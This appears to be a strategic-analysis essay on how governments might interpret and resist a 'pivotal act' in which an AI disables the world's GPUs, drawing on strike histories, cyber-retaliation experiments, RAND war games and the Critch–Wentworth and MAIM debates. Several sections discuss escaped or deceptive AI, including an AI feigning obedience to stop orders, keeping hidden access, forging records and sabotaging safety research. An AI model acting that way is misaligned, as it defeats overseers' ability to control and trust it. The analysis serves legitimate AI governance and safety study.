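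The Revolutionary Guards have continued to treat computing as a target. *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026) reports that in April they threatened American technology companies in the region, including Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft and Google. In July they said they had destroyed Amazon's data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, in reprisal for American air strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain* noted that nobody had independently verified this claim. The Guards were treating an attack on a data centre as a fair response to an attack on a nuclear plant. A government that thinks this way would probably see the loss of its own data centres as more than minor property damage.

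### Who attacks nuclear programmes, and when

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every instance between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear infrastructure in a state without nuclear weapons. They found three circumstances that made this more likely: the two countries had fought violently before, the country with the programme was highly autocratic, or their foreign policy interests diverged widely.

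Past fighting clearly raises the risk, but the increase could be modest or very large. The estimate is 2.845 on the statistical model's scale, with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8. Fox and colleagues got the same figures in 2020 when they reran the analysis with Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code. Their rerun rules out a calculation error but adds no new cases.

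The study explains why states attack and did not measure how anyone perceived the attacks, but it shows that attackers mostly choose countries they already regard as enemies. Iraq and Iran would have expected the worst from Israel even if its planes had done no harm. Some of the hostility in the historical cases must therefore come from old enmity rather than the strikes. Whoever imposed a GPU ban would also hit countries with which it had no quarrel. Brazil or Japan might start out less suspicious than Iran, but they would also have less reason to expect an attack and might find it harder to think of an innocent explanation for one.

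Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither possible military retaliation nor international condemnation deterred attackers. States accepted serious consequences when they believed that a particular country's bomb would seriously threaten them. This supports part of the hopeful position, since it shows that a government can attack out of real fear and want nothing else. It is less helpful to observers trying to judge an attacker's aims, because accepting such consequences shows that the attacker was determined but not what else it wanted. Because the sample excludes targets that already had nuclear weapons, it also cannot show whether attackers would be as bold against them.

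### Land grabs that avoided war

Seizures of territory offer a larger sample of limited acts that a state carried out first and defended afterwards, which political scientists call faits accomplis. The political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 such seizures between 1918 and 2016, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018). States have gained territory this way far more often than by threatening opponents into giving it up.

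Limited strikes and sabotage by states resemble a minimal pivotal act in several respects. According to slides from the research company NSI (2018), a fait accompli works only when the aims are limited. The actor takes its gain without waiting for a concession, often by surprise, and leaves the adversary intact. It hopes the victim will accept a small loss rather than go to war.

Faits accomplis often succeed without provoking a war. The Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* describes 65 cases since 1945 and presents Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 as the classic example. Ukraine lost about 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of its navy, with a single Ukrainian casualty. Ukraine and its allies condemned the seizure, but full-scale war did not begin until 2022, when Russia invaded the rest of the country. As in Iran, the small response to the first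 act was a poor guide to how the conflict would develop.

Victims resist more often than Crimea suggests, trying to recover the territory at once in about two thirds of cases. Altman has since collected 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, including large ones. The Dickey Center at Dartmouth College, summarising that work, notes that states now more often seize small regions and then try to avoid war, but that miscalculated seizures have sparked many of the wars since 1945. The people who started those wars had also expected their victims to see that the loss was small.

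Whether a seizure provokes a war depends partly on where it happens. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman 2015) reports that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 fell in a grey area, such as a stretch of unclear border or an island awkwardly placed between two countries. Grey areas make it easier to gain something without provoking a war, perhaps because the victim can tell itself that its real territory is untouched. A state could not tell itself this about a data centre in Virginia or Guizhou, which has a known owner and lies well inside undisputed borders that an outsider would have to cross.

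According to the NSI slides, an actor can seize something by surprise even if nobody believes its threats, but being believed helps it keep control afterwards. An actor that melted the world's GPUs would likewise not need to be believed at first. To keep governments from replacing the chips, however, it would have to convince them that it would strike again, just when it most wanted them to think it harmless.

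## How the means used and the identity of the author affect the reading

Most of the governments in these cases were reacting to aircraft, missiles or troops. Someone could disable the world's GPUs without using any of these, and might hope for a milder reaction because Stuxnet drew much less public protest than the air raids did. Researchers have used hypothetical attacks that do the same damage in different ways to test whether people react more mildly to such methods.

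### The same damage by different means

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2019. They recruited almost 1,100 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read about one attack on American infrastructure and said what retaliation they would support. Schneider's *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (2018) lists nine scenarios, all involving a power plant. In each, the attacker used a cyberattack, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon, causing economic loss, deaths or nuclear fallout.

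Kreps and Schneider reported in Good Authority that when an attack killed thousands of people, 42% of respondents supported retaliatory air strikes if it was a cyberattack, 55% if it was conventional and 62% if it was nuclear. If respondents were split evenly, each scenario had about 120 people, and the 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks has a margin of error of about 12 points. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, though Kreps and Schneider found less support for retaliation after cyberattacks in general.

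They suggested that respondents may have struggled to imagine a cyberattack killing thousands because none had yet killed anyone directly. Other possible explanations were that it is harder to tell who launched a cyberattack, that deaths from a failed power grid come days later, and that there are no bombs to frighten people. Only some of this applies to the GPU example. Nothing would explode, and the culprit might be hard to find, but the chips would fail everywhere at once and people would notice immediately.

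The experiment also measured how many people wanted to retaliate, not whether they thought the attacker was hostile. People who opposed air strikes after a cyberattack that killed thousands presumably still considered the attacker hostile. According to Marks (2019) in *The Cybersecurity 202*, the public was reluctant to fight a long cyberwar partly because many people feared that the United States would suffer more than its enemies, since it depends more on the internet.

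For *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (2023), Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave ran a conjoint experiment, varying several features of an imagined cyberattack at once to estimate how each affected people's desire to retaliate. Americans generally wanted to retaliate in kind, but they were willing to go further as deaths and economic damage increased. According to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), respondents chose the same retaliation for billions of dollars of damage as for several deaths. The attacker's reason mattered less to them than the fact of the attack.

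Both findings are evidence that people would not tolerate a minimal pivotal act. Destroying the world's AI chips would cost hundreds of billions of dollars even if nobody got hurt, and explaining the motive might not make people much more tolerant. But preventing human extinction is an unusual motive for a cyberattack, and people who believed that was the motive might give it more weight.

A quiet method may also make restraint harder to recognise. Schneider found no evidence from war games that cyber operations work well as signals, partly because it is hard to connect an operation with its effect. If observers are unsure what an attack did, they will find it even harder to tell what the attacker deliberately left alone.

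Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, tested whether deniable attacks are safer. They asked 735 US Army cadets at West Point to respond to an imagined attack in Somalia with twelve casualties, four of them American soldiers. It was either a cyberattack or an armed attack, carried out by the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor. Cadets were more likely to escalate when the attack was more deniable, but they chose milder retaliation.

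The way Sukin and Hedgecock count escalation probably explains part of this. They count as escalation both an armed reply to a cyberattack and a strike on Iran in reply to an attack by insurgents it sponsors. An armed attack by the Iranian army already involves both armed force and the state itself, so by this measure the cadets could not escalate beyond it. This way of counting doesn't affect the finding that they retaliated more mildly. If the cadets are any guide, governments would still retaliate for a deniable attack on their chips, but less severely than for an open one.

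Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment about AI chips or data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its open research questions whether sabotaging a rival's AI projects would lead to further escalation and whether world leaders would really do it.

### From survey respondents to governments

Survey respondents don't decide whether to retaliate, but their views matter because, as *Responding to Uncertainty* notes, scholars think public opinion can encourage governments to fight or discourage them from it. However, these respondents were all American, and the act in the GPU example would also destroy chips in countries whose leaders care less about opinion polls.

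Evidence from decision-makers, and from people playing them in war games, mostly agrees with the surveys. Kreps and Schneider cite war games suggesting that American decision-makers are more likely to ignore a cyberattack of any size than to respond with military force. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes games in which players taking China's side preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby diplomatically. In the accompanying survey of 800 people, 52% chose to de-escalate and 18% chose offensive options that would escalate the conflict. Sukin and Hedgecock cite research in which political elites in the United States, Singapore and India judged the intensity of an action partly by how visible it was.

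The cadets are a less certain guide to how governments would react. Like military officers in general, they are more hawkish than civilians, but they have no field experience and will start their careers far below the people who make strategic decisions.

None of these participants faced a loss that hit every major power at once. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* notes that nobody has seen how cyber operations affect a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. It concludes that academic research gives no basis for confidence that cyber operations would calm such a crisis, or even avoid making it worse.

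Researchers can also have language models play the leaders, but the results are weak evidence about humans. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. No model accommodated its opponent or withdrew, even under acute pressure. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won 75% of those with one, so a detail of the scenario could reverse the outcome. Payne also cites an earlier comparison in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. Payne considers such simulations useful only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning.

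### Secrecy and anonymity

*Secret Wars*, by the political scientist Austin Carson, explains why governments sometimes keep their enemies' secrets. In the Korean War, for example, Soviet and American airmen fought each other in the air. According to a review in Lawfare, rival great powers often knew about each other's secret operations but tacitly cooperated to hide them, to keep wars under control. Carson told E-International Relations that both sides feared being forced to escalate. A government that reveals an attack faces hawks at home who demand a response, whereas one that keeps quiet can let the attack pass, as Syria did after Israel's 2007 strike.

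A state that intervenes only by covert methods can even signal to its rivals that its aims are limited, according to the argument summarised in Small Wars Journal (2020). But this works only if the rivals find out which state is responsible. The governments Carson studied were hiding their actions mainly from the public. Someone who disabled the world's GPUs and hid from governments too would send them no such signal.

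An anonymous author would get little credit for stopping at the GPUs, because nobody would know what else that person or group could have destroyed. They may have spared the power stations on principle, or they may have been unable to reach them. Governments also could not look at the author's past conduct or hold anybody to a promise.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials in Beijing assign a probability of 0.5 to the US government being responsible, 0.3 to an escaped AI, and 0.2 to a well-meaning company. They think the probability of the attacker disabling only GPUs in the first week is 0.8 if it was the US government, 0.6 if it was an escaped AI, and 0.9 if it was the company. If nothing else fails that week, the probability that it was the company rises only from 0.2 to 0.18 ÷ (0.40 + 0.18 + 0.18), or about 0.24.

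Anonymity would not prevent accusations either. Joseph and Malis (2025) point out in *Cover Stories* that even without direct evidence, people can infer who was responsible for a covert act from who had the motive and ability to do it. Few organisations could disable chips worldwide, so suspicion would quickly fall on the leading AI companies and their governments.

The suspicion might also fall on the wrong party. In Sukin and Hedgecock's experiment, 245 cadets read about an attack by insurgents with no named sponsor, and 141 of them guessed that a state was behind it. Iran was the most common guess (44 cadets), followed by China (29) and Russia (20). The scenario did hint at foreign involvement, since the insurgents had crossed the Somali border, but it gave no reason to pick China or Russia. Governments that had just lost their chips might likewise blame a familiar but uninvolved rival.

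The author could claim responsibility anonymously, for example by revealing a detail nobody else could know. That would let the author explain the limits of the act and prove that later messages came from the same source. But governments would still not know who was making the promises in those messages.

### Companies, small states and great powers

Critch objects more to who would carry out the act than to the act itself. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, he agrees that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as when an AI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building AGI unsafely. But he disagrees that the companies developing AGI should be the ones planning to do this.

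A company would have the weakest claim to make such a decision, because it answers to its owners and not to the people whose chips it destroys. Foreign governments would also wonder whether it had acted for its own government, and an honest denial might not settle the question. Sukin and Hedgecock explain that a state never fully controls the groups it sponsors, so it can always claim that one of them acted alone. If an American company disabled the chips without Washington's knowledge, Washington's denial would sound much like the denials governments issue about their proxies.

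Other countries might hold the United States responsible even if they believed the denial. The Bush administration held states responsible for what non-state organisations did from their territory, and China could apply the same principle to a company in California.

The available experiments do not include a company as the attacker. Leal and Musgrave's respondents supported harsher retaliation against terrorist groups and state agencies than against unaffiliated individuals. A company that had destroyed property in every country would probably not be treated as leniently as an individual. Its victims might well call it a terrorist group, and its home country's rivals might treat it as an arm of the state.

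A small state such as Iceland or Singapore would look less threatening at first, since few would suspect it of seeking world domination. It could also sign treaties and accept responsibility for the act. But once it had an AI that could disable every GPU, its size would be a poor guide to its power. Other governments might also suspect that it was a front for a larger ally or for the company that had built the AI.

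If the United States or China carried out the act, the other would judge it against years of rivalry and would be slow to believe an official explanation. But a great power has cities, trade and alliances to lose, so its rivals have more hope of deterring it from going further. They might see the act as more hostile than if Iceland had done it, yet still find the great power easier to deal with.

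### An obedient AI and an escaped one

All these actors would presumably rely on an AI to carry out the act, so observers would have to judge the AI as well as the people who claimed to control it. Critch calls such an intervention "legitimately scary". He argues that invading other people's property is threatening even without AI, and that an AGI could be deceptive or misaligned in ways that nobody understands. A government might trust the people in charge but still doubt that the AI was following their orders.

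*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) shows how much could depend on this. The research organisation RAND ran four exercises in which players acted as the US president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. They were told that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents with unknown motives had carried it out.

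The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. They said an attack by China would be an act of war requiring an assertive response, partly to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They wanted a broad coalition that included China if terrorists were responsible, and quick cooperation with China to lock down networks if a rogue AI was. They could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming made them favour more aggressive responses.

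RAND's scenario did not include an obedient AI following well-meant orders. That possibility would have made the choice even harder, because negotiating with the people in charge might be sensible if the AI obeyed them but could waste the last chance to stop an escaped one. An obedient AI and an escaped one could look much alike. RAND's rogue agents spread through computer systems worldwide, took control of factories and explained nothing. An obedient AI enforcing a GPU ban would also have to operate in every country, override the owners of equipment and keep some of its methods secret.

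Efforts to contain an escaped AI could make the confusion worse. RAND's players thought it worth isolating data centres that might be compromised, whoever had launched the attack. If the AI enforcing the ban ran in one of those data centres, its operators would have good reason to resist, because isolation could end the ban. To outsiders, their resistance could look like an escaped AI defending itself.

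Officials' existing fears would also influence their response. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six other RAND exercises, about a race between the United States and China to build AGI. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. Officials who shared this concern for safety might welcome a halt to AI development if they believed that humans still controlled the AI enforcing it.

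To believe that, outsiders would need to know where the AI came from, who had given it instructions and whether it had followed them. The players in the rogue AI exercises wanted to be able to trace an AI agent to its owner, distinguish an accident from a deliberate attack, and capture copies of the AI for study. They noted that the government would depend on the owners or operators of the affected networks for information about the AI's behaviour. After a pivotal act, the most useful records would belong to the people under suspicion. An AI capable of the act could presumably also forge those records, so copies that outsiders had secured beforehand would be more convincing.

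The operators could demonstrate control by ordering the AI to stop at a moment outsiders choose. If it refused, everyone would know that something was wrong. If it stopped, outsiders could rule out open defiance, but not the possibility that the AI was waiting for a better opportunity. A more demanding test would be to order the AI to give up something a deceptive AI would badly want to keep, such as its access to the machines enforcing the ban. Outsiders would then have to make sure that it had not kept another way in.

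Testing the AI before the act could also help. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers gave models the role of research assistants inside a leading AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage its safety research. They found no confirmed case. Without a real example of sabotage, however, they had difficulty tuning the AI graders meant to detect it, and relied on people to review the transcripts. Similar tests of the AI behind a pivotal act could fail, as inspections could, if the AI recognised them.

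One government's conclusions would not automatically convince the others. In the exercises described in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, participants considered whether to share intelligence about an AI threat only with trusted partners or also with potential adversaries. If Washington established that an American company controlled its AI, Beijing would want to see the evidence. Washington might refuse to share it for fear that it could help China build such an AI.

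## When rivals would resist, before or after the act

Governments and companies that learn of the plan before the chips fail can raid the laboratory, steal its AI or hurry to finish their own. Acting then is probably much easier than resisting an AI that has just disabled chips in every country.

### The intention before the act

Critch's main argument against pivotal acts concerns this earlier period. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, he imagines an organisation that spends years preparing to shut down every other AGI project by force. It would have to hire people who could tolerate an adversarial stance towards the rest of the world. They would distrust neighbouring institutions, which would then stop wanting to work with them. As the team grew, its members would know each other less well, and a newcomer with ordinary outside opinions might seem about to betray the plan. If the team got a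 powerful AI, its members would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could shut the team down or defend themselves.

Critch expects rivals to learn, partly because staff change jobs, that the organisation was willing to invade their property. They might also fear for their own safety, since an operation against hardware could go wrong and hurt people. Frightened companies would then take more risks to finish first. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that some might want to carry out their own pivotal act. He thinks the organisation's own chief executive would be uneasy too, because someone willing to break into other companies for the greater good might one day leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against their employer.

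Keeping the planned act small does little to prevent this. Rivals would hear of the plan long before they could see where the act stopped, and if they heard a rumour that a laboratory means to destroy everybody's chips, they would have no proof that it will leave everything else alone. Even jokes could cause alarm. Critch had met people who said that an AI lab should melt all the chip factories but, when pressed, said they didn't mean it, as well as at least a dozen who did mean it.

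All this is prediction. Critch noted that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to hold the pivotal act philosophy, so he could not observe a leading lab with such a plan. AI companies also already compete hard for ordinary commercial reasons, and nobody knows how much a pivotal plan would add to that pressure.

### Replies to Critch

The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that Critch had listed the problems with a unilateral act without comparing it to any alternative. Wentworth argued that the question was whether aiming for a unilateral act would reduce the chance of human extinction much more than aiming for joint action by governments. He thought it would, because he believed a unilateral attempt was multiple orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even after allowing for other people's reactions.

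If a unilateral attempt is at least a hundred times more likely to succeed than joint action, as Wentworth claimed, joint action can have at most a 1% chance of success, since no probability can exceed 100%. Wentworth gave no calculation for this claim, which depends on governments being almost certain to fail.

Critch answered that somebody has to build an organisation capable of the act first, and the fear this causes belongs in the comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of extinction is 50% if nobody attempts anything. A unilateral plan has a 10% chance of removing the risk, but if it fails, the race it has set off raises the risk to 60%. Attempting the plan therefore raises the overall risk from 50% to 54% (0.9 × 0.6). A quieter attempt at joint action would lower it to 49.5%, even with only a 1% chance of success.

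Wentworth was pessimistic about governments partly because they had not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. There had been plenty of regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations. Wentworth thought AI would be harder to regulate, because its dangers are more difficult to notice and there is far more money to be made. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, and promised to change how he spoke about pivotal acts if Critch's alternative worked.

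Others disputed the comparison. One commenter pointed out that gain-of-function research already belongs to a decades-old bureaucracy, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as evidence that governments can build new institutions. Another recalled that opponents once got the research banned, but the ban did not last. A third argued that dangerous pathogens threaten individuals more than states, whereas an AI that convincingly showed it could overthrow a government would threaten the state itself.

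The last point helps Critch less than it seems. He wants AI companies to show surprising capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help to regulate AI. But a demonstration frightening enough to make a government pass laws might also lead that government to seize the AI from the company.

Some readers accepted Critch's warning but did not agree that his opponents had made a logical mistake. One wrote that people who favour pivotal acts are simply more pessimistic about convincing global institutions, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The same reader thought that urging AI labs to act unilaterally, without having influence over them, might be the worst of both worlds, since even talking about it could do harm and nobody could easily act on it. Another described a trade-off in which a group could do without political support only if its technical ability were unlimited,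 and vice versa, so any realistic group will need some of both. A team with only a modest technical lead would therefore depend on the tolerance of the people its act would alarm.

Critch's alternative was a change that many institutions could make together, such as an "AI immune system", a network of devices that would shut down any infrastructure running rogue AI. Yudkowsky objected, asking who would run it, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He explained that he had written "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are. Critch's version might still cause less alarm at first, because no single group would control it and it could arrive piece by piece. But once officials in a reluctant country understood what the devices did, they would have some of the same objections.

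### Stumbling into the ability

The writer Scott Alexander suggested as a compromise that nobody should found an organisation to carry out a pivotal act, but a good person who happens to end up with an AI capable of one should use it. He did not expect this norm to speed up a race, because bad people can carry out such acts regardless of the norm, and good people should be equally happy for any other good person to get there first. He worried more that somebody would act before making sure their AI was aligned, but thought they could weigh that risk against the risk of waiting.

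Whether the norm would cause a race depends on how much developers mind losing to each other. One commenter modeled this as a game between two equally capable developers, each deciding whether to speed up its AI work at the risk of a catastrophe. In one version, the first to build a safe AI immediately takes control of all other AI development, so the world runs the risk only once. The commenter found that if one developer is racing in this version, the other always does at least as well by joining, however little it cares who wins. In the other version, a second racer adds a second risk, and the commenter found that a developer joins a rival's race only if it cares enough about who wins.

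An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a developer values catastrophe at −1, winning at 1 and the other developer winning at 0.9. Each completed project has a 0.2 probability of causing a catastrophe, and the other developer is already racing. Staying out is worth 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.52. Joining gives an even chance of winning. If the winner will stop everybody else, only one project is completed and joining is worth 0.8 × 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.56, so the developer joins. If the winner won't, both projects have to avoid catastrophe, which happens with probability 0.64, and joining is worth only 0.64 × 0.95 − 0.36 ≈ 0.25. The prospect of a pivotal act therefore encourages developers to join, because another racer seems to add no risk.

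This game leaves out haste, which is a large part of Critch's worry. Now suppose the winner will carry out a pivotal act, but competition raises the risk of catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.3.

| Value of seeing the rival win | Staying out | Joining the race |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.365 |
| 0 | −0.20 | 0.05 |
| −0.5 | −0.60 | −0.125 |

Alexander's good people, who are equally happy whoever wins, stay out of the race. A developer that expects its rival to wreck its data centres may value the rival's victory at −0.5, and it joins the race despite the extra danger. With these numbers, a developer joins whenever it values the rival's victory below about 0.56. Alexander could therefore be right about developers who trust each other, and Critch about developers who don't.

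A plan to act only against GPUs might help here, if rivals believed it, because losing to someone who will leave the rest of their business alone is less bad than losing everything. But a company whose business is AI may not have much left. The norm could also spread the fear, because if every conscientious laboratory is supposed to act once it can, rivals and governments have to worry about all the leading laboratories, including those with no such plan.

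Another commenter, drawing on experience of building hardware and software systems, also argued that most teams would not gain the ability overnight, because having the idea is less than 1% of the work. Even an AI that had designed new machines would need factories to make them. Ordinary electronic components then took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive, and some took more than a year. Technicians would talk, and competitors would notice a large factory that nobody could explain. Someone replied that machines might assemble themselves from simple materials, as living things do, so fewer suppliers and staff could reveal the plan. If the first of these two commenters is right, rivals would have months or years in which to act.

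### Two models withdrawn within hours

A state can move quickly against a company even without new laws. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the government's security concern. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company disabled both models for every customer.

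Fable 5 had been out for only a few days. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter and that within hours Claude's website listed one of the models as unavailable. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company objected that other models on the market posed the same risks, and that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the order came after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House. Two days before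 the order, Anthropic's chief executive had complained of a "slow and rickety policy apparatus".

The models returned on 1 July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls what followed a licensing system in practice, though by mid-October the administration had not published the framework behind it. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns American developers that the government can suspend their flagship products with little notice.

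Nobody had accused Anthropic of planning to attack anyone. If a reported weakness in a commercial product was enough to prompt such an order, credible evidence of a plan to disable every GPU would presumably bring a faster and harsher response. The reported role of Amazon, whose data centres Anthropic uses, also suggests how the government might learn of a plan. A worried supplier or competitor could call the White House instead of having to defend itself.

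But the order worked because Anthropic obeyed it. It only restricted who could use the models and left them in Anthropic's possession, so American employees could presumably have kept using them. A similar letter would not stop a team that already had the AI it needed and was willing to break the law. Officials who understood this might send police to the building instead.

If a team expected the police to come, it would have reason to hide its preparations and act early, perhaps before it had finished checking its AI. Officials who discovered the secrecy would have more reason to suspect that the team meant harm.

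### The choice after the act

Once the chips have failed, a government has to decide whether to fight. Let p be the probability it assigns to the author being benign, s the chance that resistance would work, L the loss from submitting to a hostile author, and C the cost of resisting. Resistance prevents that loss only if the author is hostile and the resistance works, so the government should resist if

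(1 − p) × s × L > C.

Suppose L is 100 and C is 10. If resistance has a 0.5 chance of working, the government resists whenever p is below 0.8. It would resist even if it thought the author three times as likely to be benign as hostile, because 0.25 × 0.5 × 100 is 12.5, which is more than C. If resistance has only a 0.05 chance of working, the left-hand side can't exceed 5, so the government never resists, even if it is certain that the author is hostile.

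A government's failure to resist is therefore not evidence that it saw the act as benign. The commenter interstice predicts that every government would try to destroy the team, but this would hold only if governments also believed they had a reasonable chance of succeeding.

With the same numbers, narrowness alone may do little to prevent resistance. In the earlier worked example, a narrow act raised a neutral observer's p from 0.5 to 0.6, and an author who also destroyed its own hardware raised it to 0.95. The government resists if its chance of success is above 0.2 when p is 0.5, or above 0.25 when p is 0.6, so the narrow act would prevent a fight only if that chance lay between 0.2 and 0.25. When p is 0.95, the government would not fight even if it were sure to win.

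A narrow act also gives resistance a better chance of success, because it leaves armies able to fight. Suppose that after a narrow act p is 0.6 and s is 0.3. The left-hand side is then 12, so the government resists. If the author had also disabled the government's armed forces, p might be only 0.1, but s might fall to 0.05. The left-hand side would then be 4.5, so the government would submit. An author who cared only about avoiding a fight might do better with the more aggressive act.

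The calculation favours intervention much more strongly before the act. For the team's own government, a police raid might have a downside of 2 and a 0.9 chance of working. Suppose officials are 90% sure that the team is benign and think there is only a one in four chance that the plan is real. The expected gain from a raid is 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 2.25, which exceeds the downside, so they should send the police. If they expect their chance of success after the act to be 0.05, the raid is their last useful opportunity to intervene. A foreign government would need stronger evidence because it cannot send police, and sabotage or a military strike would have a far greater downside.

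### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality leaves out any harm from stopping a benign author. A government that feared uncontrolled AI would lose something if it broke the halt. Suppose the halt is worth 50 to it if the author is benign, p is 0.6 and resistance has an even chance of working. Its expected gain from resisting then falls by 0.6 × 0.5 × 50 = 15, from 20 to 5. That is less than the cost of 10, so the government does not resist. Convincing governments that AI is dangerous might therefore prevent as much resistance as convincing them that the author is benign.

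A government can also resist in ways that cost less than war. With p at 0.6 and a 0.05 chance of success, the expected gain is only 2, far too little to justify military action. But if quietly rebuilding a few data centres costs 1, the government should do that, and it might start the day after signing whatever agreement the party behind the act presents.

Angry people may fight without expecting to win. If officials think the author is probably hostile (p = 0.2) but have only a 0.05 chance of success, their expected gain is 4. If they also value hitting back at 7 for its own sake, the total is 11, which is enough for them to fight. Concern for reputation could have a similar effect, because a government that lets one group destroy its property without a fight may expect others to try.

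War and submission affect leaders differently from their countries. A president who would lose office by submitting might choose a war that mainly harms other people. A president with a frightened public might submit even though the country had a fair chance of winning.

Allies could change the result most abruptly. Suppose each government that joins a coalition adds 0.05 to the chance of success and pays its own cost of 10. With p at 0.6, resistance is worthwhile for each member only when the chance of success exceeds 0.25, which takes at least six governments. A government on its own would submit. Since each would also prefer the others to do the fighting, the coalition might never form, but an act that hits every major power on the same day gives them an obvious reason to talk. Whoever carried out the act could see no resistance for months and then face all six governments at once.

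A single government's chance of success may also rise over time. Iraq did not retaliate when it lost Osirak, but its scientists kept working in secret. A government that submits because its chance of success is 0.05 could spend the next ten years raising it to 0.3, by hiding weapons or learning how the author's AI works. An author that foresaw this would have reason to watch the government's weapons laboratories as well as its data centres, and perhaps to strike them, which would go well beyond a minimal act.

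## Whether warning or agreement in advance would change the reading

In the GPU example, governments learn of the act when their chips fail. Whoever carries out the act could instead announce beforehand what would prompt it, or ask other governments for permission. Either would remove some of the guesswork about who was responsible and what was coming next, and would also give observers time to respond.

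### A standing threat of sabotage

The best-known proposal for warning rivals in advance concerns threats between states. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers would not let a rival build a superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it controlled the system, and everyone might die if it lost control. The other powers would therefore sabotage the project before it could succeed, and a state that expects this should not make the attempt. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

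MAIM only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM involves striking before the rival has attacked anybody. In their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

States would climb an escalation ladder, starting with the mildest sabotage. They would first interfere secretly with a rival's AI project, for instance by degrading a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains that a ladder gives the target chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough. Hendrycks and Khoja add that each step shows the rival how worried the others are.

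MAIM has a much narrower target than the GPU example. Hendrycks and Khoja tie the threat to especially risky projects, above all an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research with no human involvement. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for states to distinguish such projects from acceptable uses, so that nobody wrecks a data centre that only runs consumer services. It also proposes building data centres in remote areas, where an attack need not kill civilians. A company could avoid attack under MAIM by staying out of the forbidden research. In the GPU example, it would have to give up its chips to avoid attack, so it would lose them either way.

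A MAIM strike would also reveal less. Governments already know that the United States and China have hackers and missiles, so they would not suddenly discover that somebody could reach into every country. MAIM also relies on several powers remaining able to wreck each other's projects, whereas whoever carried out the act in the GPU example could wreck everyone's and might have no retaliation to fear.

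### Who is the aggressor

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI development is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argued that the state pursuing total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, and that anyone who threatens its project is trying to preserve some balance of power.

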